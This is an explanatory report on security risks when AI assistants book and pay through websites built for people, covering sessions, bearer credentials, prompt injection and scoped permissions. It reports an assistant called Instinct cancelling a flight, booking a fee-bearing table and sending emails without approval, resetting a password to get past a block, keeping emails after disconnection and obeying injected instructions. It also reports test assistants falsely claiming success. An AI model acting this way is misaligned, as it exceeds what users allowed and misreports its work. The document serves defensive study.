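# Security risks when AI assistants book and buy through websites made for people

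## How an AI assistant books or buys through a website made for people

An AI assistant is a program built on a language model that acts for its user by clicking, typing, making phone calls and paying. People use such assistants to book hotels, flights and restaurant tables and to buy goods. Often the assistant has to work through a legacy interface, meaning a website, app or phone line built for human customers, with no way to record that software is acting for someone. A booking site, for example, can check a password, a one-time code or a card number, but it has no field for showing that a program is making the booking, who it is acting for, or the most it may pay.

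An AI assistant can book a hotel room with the user's password, but there is no record of who acted or what the user had allowed, which matters when the booking turns out wrong. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) trace the difficulty to the identity systems of the past three decades. Passwords, biometrics and single sign-on all assume a human user, and the paper argues that these systems have collapsed now that so many users are programs. That is too strong for an ordinary hotel booking, since the password still works and the booking goes through.

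A user might ask an assistant to book a hotel in Phoenix from 20 to 23 August for under $300 a night. This example comes from *A Case Study on Delegating Critical Tasks to Agentic AI*, in which Kim and Kim, two computer scientists at Arizona State University, ran an assistant on real commercial sites in 2025.

### From search to cancellation

Searching doesn't require an account. The assistant enters a city, two dates and the number of guests, and the site checks, at most, whether the traffic looks automated. Under Booking.com's *Customer terms of service* (2025), the company may block visitors it suspects of running too many searches, gathering prices by software or using an AI assistant without permission. Otherwise anyone can view the results page, and its design relies on the reader to judge whether a prominently displayed result is a good match.

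The site does not check whether a room suits the customer. It displays the price, the cancellation rules and any prepayment, and relies on the customer to read them before clicking. It cannot enforce the user's limit of "under $300 a night" because the user gave that limit only to the assistant. The limit also leaves unclear whether taxes and charges count. Booking.com's customers owe any that apply on top of the room price, so a $285 room may well cost more than $300 a night. A person would look at the total and decide whether that matters, but the assistant has to guess or ask the user.

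Most of the checks come at login. The site requires a password, often a one-time code sent to the user's email address or phone, and sometimes a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Kim and Kim ran into all of these in 2025. Booking.com required email verification and a CAPTCHA, and Amazon required a password and a texted code. American Express refused the login even with a real customer's username and password, because its systems detected that the browser was under remote control.

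Checks of this kind are authentication, which means checking who is making a request. For the Phoenix booking, they establish that someone knows the user's password and can read the user's email. The designers of login pages assumed that this person was the user and would still be at the screen a minute later. That assumption is no longer safe when an assistant is using the browser. If the assistant can open the user's inbox, it can read an emailed code itself. If it cannot, the user types in the code, solves the CAPTCHA and hands the browser back. The CAPTCHA has then confirmed that a human was present, but a program does the clicking that follows.

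That stretch is the session, the period after login when a site treats every request from the browser as the user's. The site tracks it with a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with each request. *Session Management*, part of the 2025 digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, explains that if people had to present their credentials continually, they would find workarounds that defeated the purpose of requiring them. In the Phoenix booking, one login covers every step from the guest details to the payment button.

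The guest details are a name, an email address and a phone number. A site can check that an email address has the right form, but it can't easily check that it is the right address, and it relies on people knowing how to spell their own names. Booking.com warns in its terms that customers who enter wrong details may be unable to use what they booked. The email address needs the most care because the confirmation goes there.

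To take payment, the site collects the card details and requests approval from the issuer, the bank that issued the card. Booking.com stores payment details for later bookings if the customer consents, so a returning customer may not have to type them again. The customer then clicks a button or ticks a box to complete the booking. Doing so accepts the site's terms and the hotel's policies, and the hotel may immediately take a non-refundable payment. Many people tick the box without reading the terms, but when an assistant makes the booking, the customer may never have seen the page at all.

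The user may first see the hotel and the price in the confirmation email, which can also contain what is needed to cancel the booking. Exely's *How a guest can cancel a booking made at the property website* describes hotel booking software that lets a guest copy an access code from the email, open the booking with it, pick a reason and cancel. University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Travel industry booking websites’ vulnerabilities compromise user’s data* covers hotel sites where a reservation link was enough to view, change or cancel a stay. An assistant that can read the user's email therefore does not need the user's password to cancel the Phoenix booking. Whether the mistake costs anything depends on the hotel's cancellation policy.

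### Four routes into the site

Not every assistant goes through all of these steps. Some run in a browser on the user's own machine, where the user may have logged in to the booking site weeks ago. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, a help page for the company's browser, describes a mode in which the assistant can use sites where the user is already signed in. In that mode, the assistant would start the Phoenix errand with the account open, skipping the login step and every check the site makes there.

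An assistant can also operate a remote browser on a computer run by its provider. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the assistant pauses when a site requires a login and prompts the user to take over. The system captures no screenshots while the user types, which helps keep the password from the assistant. But the cookies stay in the remote browser from one task to the next, so the assistant can keep using the account without having seen the password. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a more cautious arrangement, telling users to keep tasks to public websites that require neither sign-in nor payment. Within those limits, an assistant could find the Phoenix hotel but would have to leave the booking to the user.

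An assistant with a synthetic voice can also phone the hotel or the booking site's customer service, which involves no cookies or CAPTCHAs. Booking.com suggests that customers have their confirmation number, reservation PIN, contact details and email address ready when they get in touch. An assistant with access to the user's inbox will probably find most of these there. A clerk who relies on such details is checking what the caller knows, and has little other evidence of who is calling.

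The remaining route is an interface built for software, usually called an API, which lets one program send structured requests to another. ChatGPT may use a connected app of this kind instead of its cloud browser when the app can do the job directly. An API can give the assistant its own identity and set conditions on what it may do. This route is available only if the site's owner has chosen to build an API and give the assistant access.

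On the other routes, the assistant mostly depends on bearer credentials, which are secrets that work for whoever holds them. The IETF's internet standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use without further proof. Passwords, ordinary session cookies and card numbers work the same way. Anyone who holds the cookie from the user's login can book or cancel the Phoenix room.

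An assistant that acts with the user's own login is impersonating the user, because the site has only the user on record. Computer security has long distinguished this from delegation, in which the assistant acts for the user under its own identity, with authority that the user has granted and can withdraw. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues explain that when A impersonates B, A is indistinguishable from B within the agreed set of rights. When B delegates to A, A keeps a separate identity and everyone understands that A is representing B. For the Phoenix stay, the booking site's log shows under impersonation only that the user booked a room, while under delegation it would show that the assistant booked it for the user.

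The user has usually invited this impersonation, though the word suggests fraud. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonating credential can be narrow, short-lived or single-use, but a shared password or a live session normally has no such limits. Businesses also share credentials with AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while the rest run them on shared keys or on credentials inherited from a person.

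### What a logged-in session permits

Authentication establishes whose account is in use. Authorisation is the separate decision about whether to allow a particular request, such as booking a room for $450. A booking site typically bases that decision on the account alone, so a browser with the account holder's cookie can do anything the account holder is allowed to do.

The user in the Phoenix example wanted one three-night stay, but the session that lets the assistant book it will generally also let it cancel next month's trip, change the dates or the guest's name on another reservation, replace the contact address, and charge the stored card for something else. Even a user who wanted only a search may have granted all this access by leaving the account logged in. The session lacks scope, meaning limits on which actions are permitted, on which site, for how much money and for how long.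 A scope for this errand might read "one booking in Phoenix, 20 to 23 August, at most $900 before tax, valid until midnight". An ordinary session cookie cannot express such conditions. If the assistant hands part of the job to another program, the scope should shrink again. Otsuka and colleagues state the rule that every handover must narrow the set of permitted actions.

Time limits on sessions help less than one might hope. Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, the technical standard for cookies, gives two weeks as a reasonable life for a typical session. NIST is stricter and requires services to make users log in again periodically, to confirm that they are still present, and to end sessions after a period of inactivity. But an assistant's clicks reset the inactivity timer, so a user could close their laptop and go to bed while the assistant keeps a remote browser session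 active. For access tokens, the credentials that let one application use another on a user's behalf, NIST forbids services to infer from the token alone that the user is present. The same caution would suit a cookie in a browser that an assistant operates.

A broad session is dangerous mainly because other people can write text that the assistant will read. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the underlying problem using an example from Tymshare, a computing company. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code, with permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the records because it had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not.

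Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources" with no way to specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program that one party tricks into using authority it holds from another. Barth found the same weakness in cookies. A browser may attach the user's cookie to a request triggered by a stranger's page, which lets the stranger choose an action that the user's login authorizes.

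An AI assistant is more exposed than Hardy's compiler because its instructions and the pages it reads both arrive as ordinary language. Prompt injection is text in a page or message that an AI assistant treats as an instruction even though it did not come from the user. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's warning that a malicious page could trick the assistant into "a harmful action on a site the user has logged into". In the Phoenix errand, text on one hotel's page might steer the assistant into booking that hotel at a price the user had ruled out. The assistant would then be the confused deputy, because it would be following the hotel's text while using the user's session to pay.

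Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a thing and carries the permission to use it. For a hotel booking, the nearest equivalent would be a permission that identifies the Phoenix stay and gives access to nothing else. OAuth, a standard for granting a program some of an account's powers, can set roughly this kind of limit where a site supports it. With such a permission, the assistant could not cancel another trip, no matter what it had read, but it could still pick a bad hotel at $290.

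### The booking reference, an older weak credential

Travel companies had trouble with credentials of this kind long before AI assistants existed. Many airlines let a passenger open a booking with a surname and a six-character booking reference. Karsten Nohl and Nemanja Nikodijević of Security Research Labs (SRLabs), a Berlin consultancy, examined the practice. SRLabs' *Legacy booking systems disclose travelers’ private information* (2016) explains that the reference serves as a password, yet airlines print it on boarding passes and luggage tags, and passengers cannot change it. Anyone who has it can see the traveller's contact details and, with most airlines, change the flight. The researchers also showed that automated guessing could find working references within hours, given only a surname.

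*Flight Booking Systems Lack Basic Privacy Safeguards, Researchers Say* (2016), a Reuters report in Fortune, includes responses to the findings from the three companies that ran most of the world's reservations. Amadeus promised to take the findings into account and said it already protected its systems against automated attacks of this sort. Sabre declined to discuss its security, and Travelport did not respond. Edward Hasbrouck, a travel privacy campaigner, had been describing the weakness for years. The researchers added, in a point relevant to assistants, that the systems kept no log of who had looked at a booking, so travellers could never find out.

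The pattern persisted ten years later. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6376* (2026), an entry in a public list of software vulnerabilities, records that the airline SpiceJet showed full passenger and travel details to anyone with a booking reference and a last name. The entry rates the severity as high and files the flaw under "Missing Authentication for Critical Function". It covers only one airline, which may not represent the industry, and it mentions reading bookings but not changing them. Still, security specialists now class this kind of access as a defect, though airlines long offered it as a convenience. A forwarded itinerary can therefore be enough for an assistant to act on a flight without logging in, which leaves the user no session to end.

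### Whose permission counts

The user, the site and the issuer can each have a say in whether an assistant may make the Phoenix booking. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 differ a good deal in whose permission was missing.

People think first of the user's permission, which is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Donald Kossmann, technology chief of the payment-dispute company Chargebacks911, argues in Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* that security teams wrongly take a technically authorised transaction as proof of what the customer wanted. His company earns its money from disputes, so he has an interest in the claim, but the Phoenix example supports it. An assistant with a valid session could book 20 to 23 September by mistake, with no attacker involved, and the booking would pass every check.

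A user cannot give an AI assistant permission on the website's behalf. Under Booking.com's September 2025 terms, customers must not let anyone else use their accounts and are responsible for whatever happens there. The terms also prohibit bookings by AI assistants, including those that work through the customer's own browser, unless the company has given written permission. If a customer breaks the terms, Booking.com may cancel the booking and close the account, even if the customer authorised everything the assistant did. Depending on the circumstances, the customer may get no refund.

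Such policies are common enough to hold the market back. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* that, at a conference in June 2026, the technology consultant Matt Maher named them, along with security checks and missing standards, among the reasons customers still could not easily have an assistant complete a purchase. The policies also discourage assistants from identifying themselves. An assistant could do so, for example by signing its web requests, but the site could then turn it away, so it has a better chance of getting the room if it passes for the user.

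The card issuer can intervene only when the customer pays at the time of booking. Restaurant customers often pay nothing until after the meal, which is why Ben Leventhal, who runs a dining rewards company, told the same conference that payment fraud worried him less than the unsolved problem of verifying who an assistant is acting for. The issuer does decide whether to approve the Phoenix hotel payment, but an ordinary card charge shows it the merchant and the amount, and little about what the customer asked for. An $870 charge from the hotel looks the same whether the room is for August or September. Card tokens, which replace the card number and work only under set conditions, are an attempt to give the issuer more information.

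## The Instinct assistant: a cancelled flight and an unwanted reservation

In August and September 2026, people using an AI assistant called Instinct complained that it had cancelled a flight, booked a restaurant table and sent an email, all without their approval. None of these cases needed an attacker. Instinct was using access its users had given it, so there was no obvious reason for the websites and mail services to block its actions.

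Spear Street Technology, a San Francisco startup, makes Instinct and admits users by invitation. Investors had valued the company at $10 billion by late September, according to Constantin's *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (2026). Users message the assistant on iMessage or WhatsApp. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that they can connect it to a credit card, Google email and calendar, the password manager 1Password and the workplace chat service Slack.

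According to *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)* (Zeeb, 2026), Instinct's chat is connected to a cloud computer with a browser and stored logins, which lets the assistant keep working between messages. Zeeb writes for a competitor, Vellum, but draws on Instinct's website and legal documents. Under Instinct's terms, the user appoints it to enter into binding agreements on their behalf and takes responsibility for the consequences.

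The assistant often does what people want. One early user, who writes the newsletter Fintech Brainfood, asked it to book a family Sunday lunch, and it found the right pub, got through an awkward web form and made the booking. Another, Sheel Mohnot, counted 15 completed jobs in five days. Without a count of the errands that went well, a few complaints can't show how common failures are, so they don't establish Direct Message News's claim that the failures "are not edge cases".

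Instinct can also get past checks that sites designed for people to complete. *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table*, an article by Captain Compliance, which sells privacy software, describes a user's worry after Instinct took a sign-up code from her email to finish a booking on Resy, a restaurant reservation platform. The investor Anish Acharya reported that when a site blocked a purchase, Instinct reset a password on its own and completed the purchase.

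### The cancelled flight

A user posted on X that they had asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight, and that it cancelled the flight before showing what the cancellation would cost. Direct Message News, which reported the post, includes no confirmation from an airline or another witness. It also doesn't give the fare or say whether the user got any money back.

The assistant most likely made the mistake on the cancellation page. Many travel sites calculate a refund only after the customer has opened the booking and begun to cancel it, then show the amount beside a button that makes the cancellation final. An assistant that only wants to check the refund has to go through the same steps as a person, and if it clicks that button instead of leaving the page, it cancels the booking.

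That explanation is a guess, because the post doesn't establish which pages Instinct opened. Instinct may instead have misread the question as a request to cancel. Either way, the airline would have seen a valid login followed by a cancellation. View-only access to the booking would have prevented the cancellation in both cases.

Instinct sometimes checks with the user before acting. In *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache*, Yang describes a venture capitalist, Yuechen Zhao, who asked it to look up hotels on Booking.com. Instinct then offered to fill in the booking form. Zhao could still decline at that point, whereas the airline passenger apparently learned of the cancellation after it had happened.

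### The $200 table

A man in Los Angeles reported a $200 charge for a restaurant reservation that Instinct had made without his authorisation. This account, too, comes from the user's own post on X. Direct Message News calls the charge a no-show fee in its headline and a cancellation fee in the article. If it was a no-show fee, he may not have known about the reservation until its time had passed, whereas a cancellation fee suggests he found it and cancelled too late.

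Fees like this have become more common. WBUR's *The future of restaurants* (2024) reported that 17% of restaurants had cancellation fees, up from 4% in 2019. It also described a Boston restaurant that charged a customer $250 when he cancelled because he was in hospital. A $200 fee for an unused table is therefore plausible.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the pizzeria Pizzata requires a credit card to hold a table through the booking service OpenTable and charges no-shows $15 a person. Customers first get three reminder texts and a 20-minute grace period. At Pizzata's rate, a $200 fee would require a party of more than 13, so the Los Angeles restaurant probably charged much more per person.

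This kind of booking is risky for an assistant to make because the charge may come days later. The card serves as a guarantee, so the card issuer may have no charge to question on the day of the booking. A $50 spending cap may not help either, because a reservation that costs nothing that day appears to comply unless the cap also counts the no-show fee.

Reminders could still have helped the Los Angeles user catch the mistake, but only if they reached him. They go to the contact details on the reservation, and Instinct has its own phone number. If Instinct gave the restaurant that number, the texts would have gone to the assistant that made the mistake. It is unclear from the published account which number the restaurant had.

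### Activity too fast for a person

Resy temporarily suspended another user's account after Instinct bombarded the platform with reservation attempts. Direct Message News cites Business Insider for this case, so it is somewhat better supported than the two that rest only on posts. The problem was the rate of requests. A person might refresh the page a few times, but software can keep trying all day, and a booking platform has good reason to treat that as abuse.

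A similar problem arose on eBay in early October, when more than 20 new listings appeared in quick succession on the account of Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer who was experimenting with Instinct. According to Gazetteer SF's *the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026), eBay suspected that someone had broken in. It removed the listings, reset his password, locked the account and suggested he consider running antivirus software.

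eBay was partly right, because something other than Wennerberg was using the account. What it couldn't see was that he had invited it. Both companies had only the customer's account to act against, so the customer lost access because of the assistant's behaviour. If Instinct had had its own identity on these sites, they could have told it to slow down, or blocked it and left the user's account alone.

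The developer could limit how fast the assistant works, which would spare restaurants some of the traffic and make lockouts less likely. But a slower assistant would also be harder to distinguish from a person, because unusual speed is one of the few signs of automation that a legacy interface can detect. Resy has since banned bots outright, according to *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026).

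### An email sent too soon

Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct had sent an email on her behalf without checking with her first. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* dates the episode to 21 August 2026, and the evidence is her own post. She called the message innocuous but disconnected her email anyway, writing, "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero."

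A second account makes hers easier to believe. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes using Instinct to work on a reply to a company's press representative. The assistant sent the message while Bhatia was still deciding what to write, treating a request for help with the wording as permission to send. As with Stanton's email, nothing bad came of it.

The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) argues that sending is worse than reading because nobody can take back an email once the recipient has seen it. Many bookings are similar, since the money spent on a non-refundable room, or a seat cancelled on a full flight, may be just as hard to get back. But the article understates the risk of reading, which it calls recoverable. An assistant can copy what it reads, and the user may have trouble deleting the copies.

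### The inbox after disconnection

Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, ran into this problem the same week. She disconnected Instinct from her Google account at 11 a.m., and at 2 p.m. it sent her a summary of her inbox. When she asked why, the assistant replied that it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches.

An AI assistant's explanation of its own workings is weak evidence, but Vo also found the full text of messages in the data she exported from Instinct. AI Incident Database's *Instinct* adds that the last stored email reportedly predated the disconnection. This suggests that Instinct had kept old copies rather than still having access to Gmail, though nobody has confirmed continued access. Google had probably stopped answering Instinct's requests, as it should have.

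Disconnecting an account withdraws the permission to fetch more mail, and Google can enforce that on its own servers. But Google can't delete what Spear Street has already copied to other servers. A user who clicks "disconnect" may reasonably expect it to both stop access and delete the copies. At first Vo could not delete the stored records, and another user, Peter Yang, said that Instinct had refused to delete his.

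An assistant that keeps a copy of a booking confirmation may still be able to change or cancel the trip after the user disconnects the inbox. A password stored on the assistant's computer also keeps working. To withdraw that access, the user would have to change the password at the airline or hotel site, and preferably end any open sessions.

Alex Cohen, a co-founder of Hello Patient, tested another weakness, prompt injection, by emailing hostile instructions to his own inbox. Instinct followed them and returned a summary of his open tasks. Cohen then deleted his account. The problems Vo and Stanton had did not involve a hostile message.

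### What the company changed

After these complaints, the company added a tool in Instinct's settings for deleting data taken from other services. This fixes part of the problem that Vo and Peter Yang found. Bhatia wrote in October that disconnecting Gmail still did not delete the stored emails, and that users had to ask for deletion separately. Someone who does not know about the tool could disconnect their account and leave the copies in place.

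Spear Street also told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the security concerns seriously. According to the AI Incident Database, Spear Street said it had made changes to prevent some actions. Those actions are not listed in the entry, so it is unclear whether they include cancelling a flight or reserving a table with a penalty attached.

Bhatia's premature email suggests that the changes were incomplete. He had used Instinct for about a month by mid-October, so the email probably went out after the company's statement in August. He has since told the assistant to always ask for permission. That instruction may help, but only if Instinct interprets it correctly each time. A send button that only the user can press would not depend on the assistant's judgement.

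### Phone calls and the EU disclosure rule

Instinct also phones businesses. The person who answers has little evidence of who is calling, and may be unsure whether the caller is human if the synthetic voice is convincing.

The European Union has required disclosure in such cases since 2 August 2026. Constantin explains that under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI. The only exception Constantin mentions is when this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The disclosure must be clear and come at the start of the interaction, and it protects anyone who answers the phone, even if they are not the provider's customer.

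Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty also applies to providers based outside the EU, even if their computers are in California. Instinct has not said whether it operates in Europe. A grace period that ended on 2 December covered only the marking obligations for systems already on the market, so it gave no extra time to assistants that make phone calls.

The rule is meant to prevent calls like the one received by Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine. The caller sounded like a very realistic human, though something seemed slightly off, and it confirmed that it was an AI only when Strauss asked. He told it never to ring again. Britain is outside the EU, but under Article 50 an answer given only on request would come too late.

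If the caller had said at the start that it was an AI, Strauss could have ended the call sooner or set conditions for taking the booking. He still would not have known who wanted the table or whether that person had approved the reservation. An assistant can truthfully say it is an AI and still book the wrong evening, and a dishonest caller can say the same thing and give someone else's name.

Article 50 would probably have made no difference to the cancelled flight or the suspended Resy account either, because it concerns systems that interact with people, and in both cases Instinct appears to have been dealing with websites. A site's owner might well want to know that software was filling in the form, but a duty to tell the person on the phone does not provide a way to disclose this on a website.

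Even when the caller is human, a restaurant can't tell from the call whether the customer authorized the booking. Reuters found that Meta had tested using human contractors to place calls for its assistant, Muse. A contractor has no artificial voice to disclose, but the restaurant still has to take the contractor's word that a customer wants the table. A text to the customer's own phone, asking them to approve the booking and any no-show fee, would be a better check.

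## A test on real booking sites, and permissions limited to one task

In their 2025 experiment, Kim and Kim had an AI assistant try three tasks on real websites: booking the Phoenix hotel on Booking.com, buying a product on Amazon and making a wire transfer through American Express. Unlike the assistant that Instinct's users complained about, which completed actions nobody had approved, this one mostly failed to complete its tasks. Some of its mistakes would still have cost money if the researchers had let it pay.

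### Fifteen attempts in 2025

Kim and Kim used two of Meta's small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. Both were much weaker than the best commercial models of the time. The assistant controlled a Firefox browser on a server and had five attempts at each errand. The researchers designed every attempt to stop before any money moved.

None of the five hotel attempts succeeded. The assistant entered the destination and applied a four-star filter, but it could not work the graphical controls for dates, guests and rooms. Some attempts still reached the login page, where security checks stopped the assistant until a person stepped in. In many cases it then concluded that it had completed the task, so a user who believed it could arrive in Phoenix without a room. Kim and Kim recorded hallucinations, meaning false conclusions or statements by the model,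 in four of the five attempts.

On Amazon, three of the five attempts reached the payment page, which counted as completion. A person had to log in each time. Only one of the three went smoothly. In another, the assistant wrongly decided it had failed and asked for help. In the third, it carried on after its session expired until the researchers stopped it. The two failed attempts left the same item in the basket more than once. Amazon's checkout covers everything in the basket, so the user could have paid for the duplicates.

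The American Express attempts all ended at the blocked login, though at least once the assistant concluded that it had reached the transfer page.

Five attempts are too few to establish a success rate. For three successes out of five, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%, and zero out of five is compatible with a true rate as high as 52%. The descriptions of what went wrong are more useful. The hotel attempts repeatedly failed at the same controls, so the same models would probably have kept failing there. The duplicated items show that this mistake can happen on a real shopping site, but not how often. The server also had no browsing history or home internet address, so the sites may have been more likely to flag it as suspicious than an assistant on someone's laptop.

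### What assistants could complete in 2026

Newer models do much better, although the results depend heavily on the test. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set assistants 153 tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases and reservations. People first identified the web request that would place each order, and software blocked that request when an assistant sent it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall, completing 33.3% of all tasks but only 23.1% of the travel ones. Two other models tied for the best travel score, at 30.8%. Travel scores rise in steps of 7.7 points, which suggests there were only about 13 travel tasks, too few to rank the models reliably. Many failures came from the sites' defences against bots, and in others the assistant refused the task or stopped before the last step. All eight models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have since come out.

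Three newer models completed between 50% and 64% of errands in a test by Wajo AI, a company that makes an assistant called Fo. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the three and that Fo reached 71%. Wajo AI tested its own product on simulated businesses, so these figures may not carry over to Booking.com. In the transcripts, when shipping costs pushed an order over the user's budget, Fo stopped at the checkout, while a model with only basic instructions paid and reported the overspending afterwards.

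In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) found that the best assistant completed 98% of a set of simulated office tasks in June 2026, up from 43% in March 2024. Unintended harmful actions, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks to 1.9%. An assistant of late 2026 is therefore unlikely to get stuck on a calendar the way the small Llama models did. But it is more likely to reach the payment button, so its remaining mistakes are more likely to cost money.

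### A website that enforces the user's limits

In response to their 2025 results, Kim and Kim built a prototype website that checks an assistant's choices against the user's limits. The user logs in, picks a product purchase, hotel booking or flight, and enters the conditions, which for a hotel are the location, dates and maximum price. The site rejects any choice that doesn't meet them, so a $450 room in Phoenix would fail the price check no matter why the assistant chose it.

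A separate cap blocks any payment totaling more than $1,000. This limit is cruder because it doesn't depend on the task. Three nights at just under $300 each cost almost $900, so taxes and charges of a little over 11% would push the total past the cap. The site would then refuse a booking that the user might well have accepted.

The prototype also hides the user's card number and postal address from the assistant. It encrypts and stores them, and gives the assistant only tokens that stand in for them. The assistant can ask the site to use the card without reading the number, so it can't copy the number or pass it on.

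The site logs out an inactive assistant after ten minutes and signs it out when the task is complete. Signing it out on completion would help with an assistant that keeps going after it has finished, as happened on Amazon. This works best if the site decides when the task is over, for instance when a payment goes through, because the hotel attempts show that an assistant's report of whether it has finished is unreliable.

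Only a limit on quantity would catch the duplicate items. Two $40 items each pass a $50 price check, and together they are far below $1,000. Kim and Kim don't list a quantity limit among the conditions a user can set. Their prototype simulated its payments, and they left a proper evaluation for later.

### Short-lived keys from a separate service

The 2025 prototype still relied on a username and password. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, describe a successor that gives the assistant its own identity. A separate service called Auth, part of an open-source security toolkit, issues the assistant a session key, a secret that works for a limited time. Auth keeps a register of users, websites and assistants, and puts each assistant in a high-, medium- or low-trust group.

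In the paper's example, the user is called Alice. The delegation works as follows:

1. Alice asks Auth for a key for her assistant and states the assistant's trust level. Auth looks up how long such a key may last, creates it and sends Alice its ID, but not the key itself.
2. Alice gives the ID to the assistant, which uses it to request the key from Auth. Auth checks that the assistant belongs to the right group, sends the key and records the assistant as an owner. It refuses any repeat request.
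3. The assistant opens the website's login page, which displays a random 32-digit number. The assistant combines this number with the key to compute a code, and submits the code along with the key's ID.
4. The website requests the same key from Auth, which checks that the website is entitled to it and sends it with the assistant's trust group.
5. The website computes the code for itself. If the two codes match, it logs the assistant in.
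6. The website checks each request for Alice's data against the permissions she has set, and ends the session when the time runs out.

Both sides compute HMAC(*K*, *N*), where *K* is the key, *N* is the random number and HMAC is a standard function for proving knowledge of a secret. The number changes at every login, so a thief who copies one code can't reuse it at the next. A thief who copied the key itself could do damage only until it expires. A high-trust key expires two hours after first use, and within a day in any case. For a low-trust key, the limits are five minutes and six hours.

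Kim and Kim tested the system with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in five trials per condition. Every login with a valid key succeeded and every login with an invalid one failed. A low-trust assistant could read Alice's email address but not her phone number. Auth refused all repeat requests and all requests from assistants outside the permitted group, and every session ended on time. These results are encouraging, but they mostly confirm that the software follows its own rules. Kim and Kim have not yet formally verified that no sequence of messages can get around those rules.

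Successful attempts took 127 to 140 seconds on average, from starting the assistant to retrieving the data. Refused attempts took about 99 seconds without reaching the website, so most of the delay probably came from the model. Everything ran on one supercomputer, so these times leave out network delays. By Kim and Kim's formula, a purchase that needs an address, a card and a phone number would add 13 network delays, or about two-thirds of a second at 50 milliseconds each.

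The permissions in this test covered personal data and time. A high-trust assistant could retrieve Alice's card information and make a simulated purchase, but the paper describes no limits on price or dates like those in the 2025 prototype. The Phoenix booking would need both kinds of limit, and Booking.com would have to agree to support them.

### What an OAuth token allows

Many websites can already issue limited credentials through OAuth. The assistant sends the user to a page run by the site, where the user logs in and sees which permissions the assistant is requesting. If the user approves, the site's authorisation server issues an access token. The assistant sends that token with each request to the site's API and never needs the user's password. The user can later revoke the token without changing the password or affecting any other app.

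Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth works well for a single handover of authority, such as from a user to an assistant, but less well when that assistant passes work to a second one. They also note that OAuth has no mapping between scopes and what an AI assistant can do.

An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label, such as "view bookings" or "make bookings", that the site defines in advance for all customers. A token for making bookings might stop the assistant from changing the account's email address or cancelling next month's trip. But it would still let the assistant reserve a $2,000 suite in September, or reserve it twice.

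A permission such as "one hotel, three nights, under $900" sets limits that the user chose for one errand, and the site has to check the booking against each of them before accepting it. To enforce "one", the site must also record whether the assistant has already used the permission. If the connection drops just after the assistant clicks the button, the assistant may not know whether the booking went through and may try again, booking a second room. Extensions to OAuth can carry more detailed conditions than a label, but they help only if the booking site supports and checks them.

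### Proposals for permissions that fit the task

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys the many proposed ways to tie a permission to a particular task and compares what each one depends on. El Helou and colleagues, for example, issue tokens whose scopes match the meaning of the user's request. The user doesn't have to fill in a form, but a poor match could give the assistant too much or too little power.

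A system called SUDP keeps the user's login in a separate program, the custodian, so the assistant never has it. The user approves a description of one operation, and the custodian carries out only an operation that matches it. For the Phoenix trip, the description could include the hotel, the dates and the total price. The protection depends partly on whether the user reads the description before approving it.

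Other systems check the assistant's actions as it works. Progent compares each action and its details with a set of rules, and requires approval to loosen those rules. Bounded Agents also tracks past actions and the remaining budget, which a system needs to know to refuse a second hotel room. Payment companies are developing signed purchase limits for a similar purpose.

Most of this is little use on a site that has built nothing for assistants. ceLLMate is more promising there because it intercepts the browser's requests to a website, so it could in principle allow a search and block a cancellation. But it needs to know what each request does, and a redesign of the site could make that information outdated.

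Timing also makes permissions hard to set, because the user grants them before the assistant has found a hotel. A very narrow permission may rule out the best option, and a broad one may allow a bad one. Splitting the task would help, because the assistant could search without being able to book, then receive permission to book the chosen hotel at the displayed price. The user would have to make two decisions, but would know the hotel and price when making the second.

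### What narrower interfaces take away

Restricting what an assistant can do on a site also has drawbacks, which Yang and Hu (2026) measured in *The Agent in the Middle*. They tested whether a malicious user could still exploit 44 known security flaws in twelve families of web applications through an AI assistant. The assistant used an interface built for software and had no access to the ordinary web pages. Because the user was the attacker, the experiment tests how well the site is protected, not the user.

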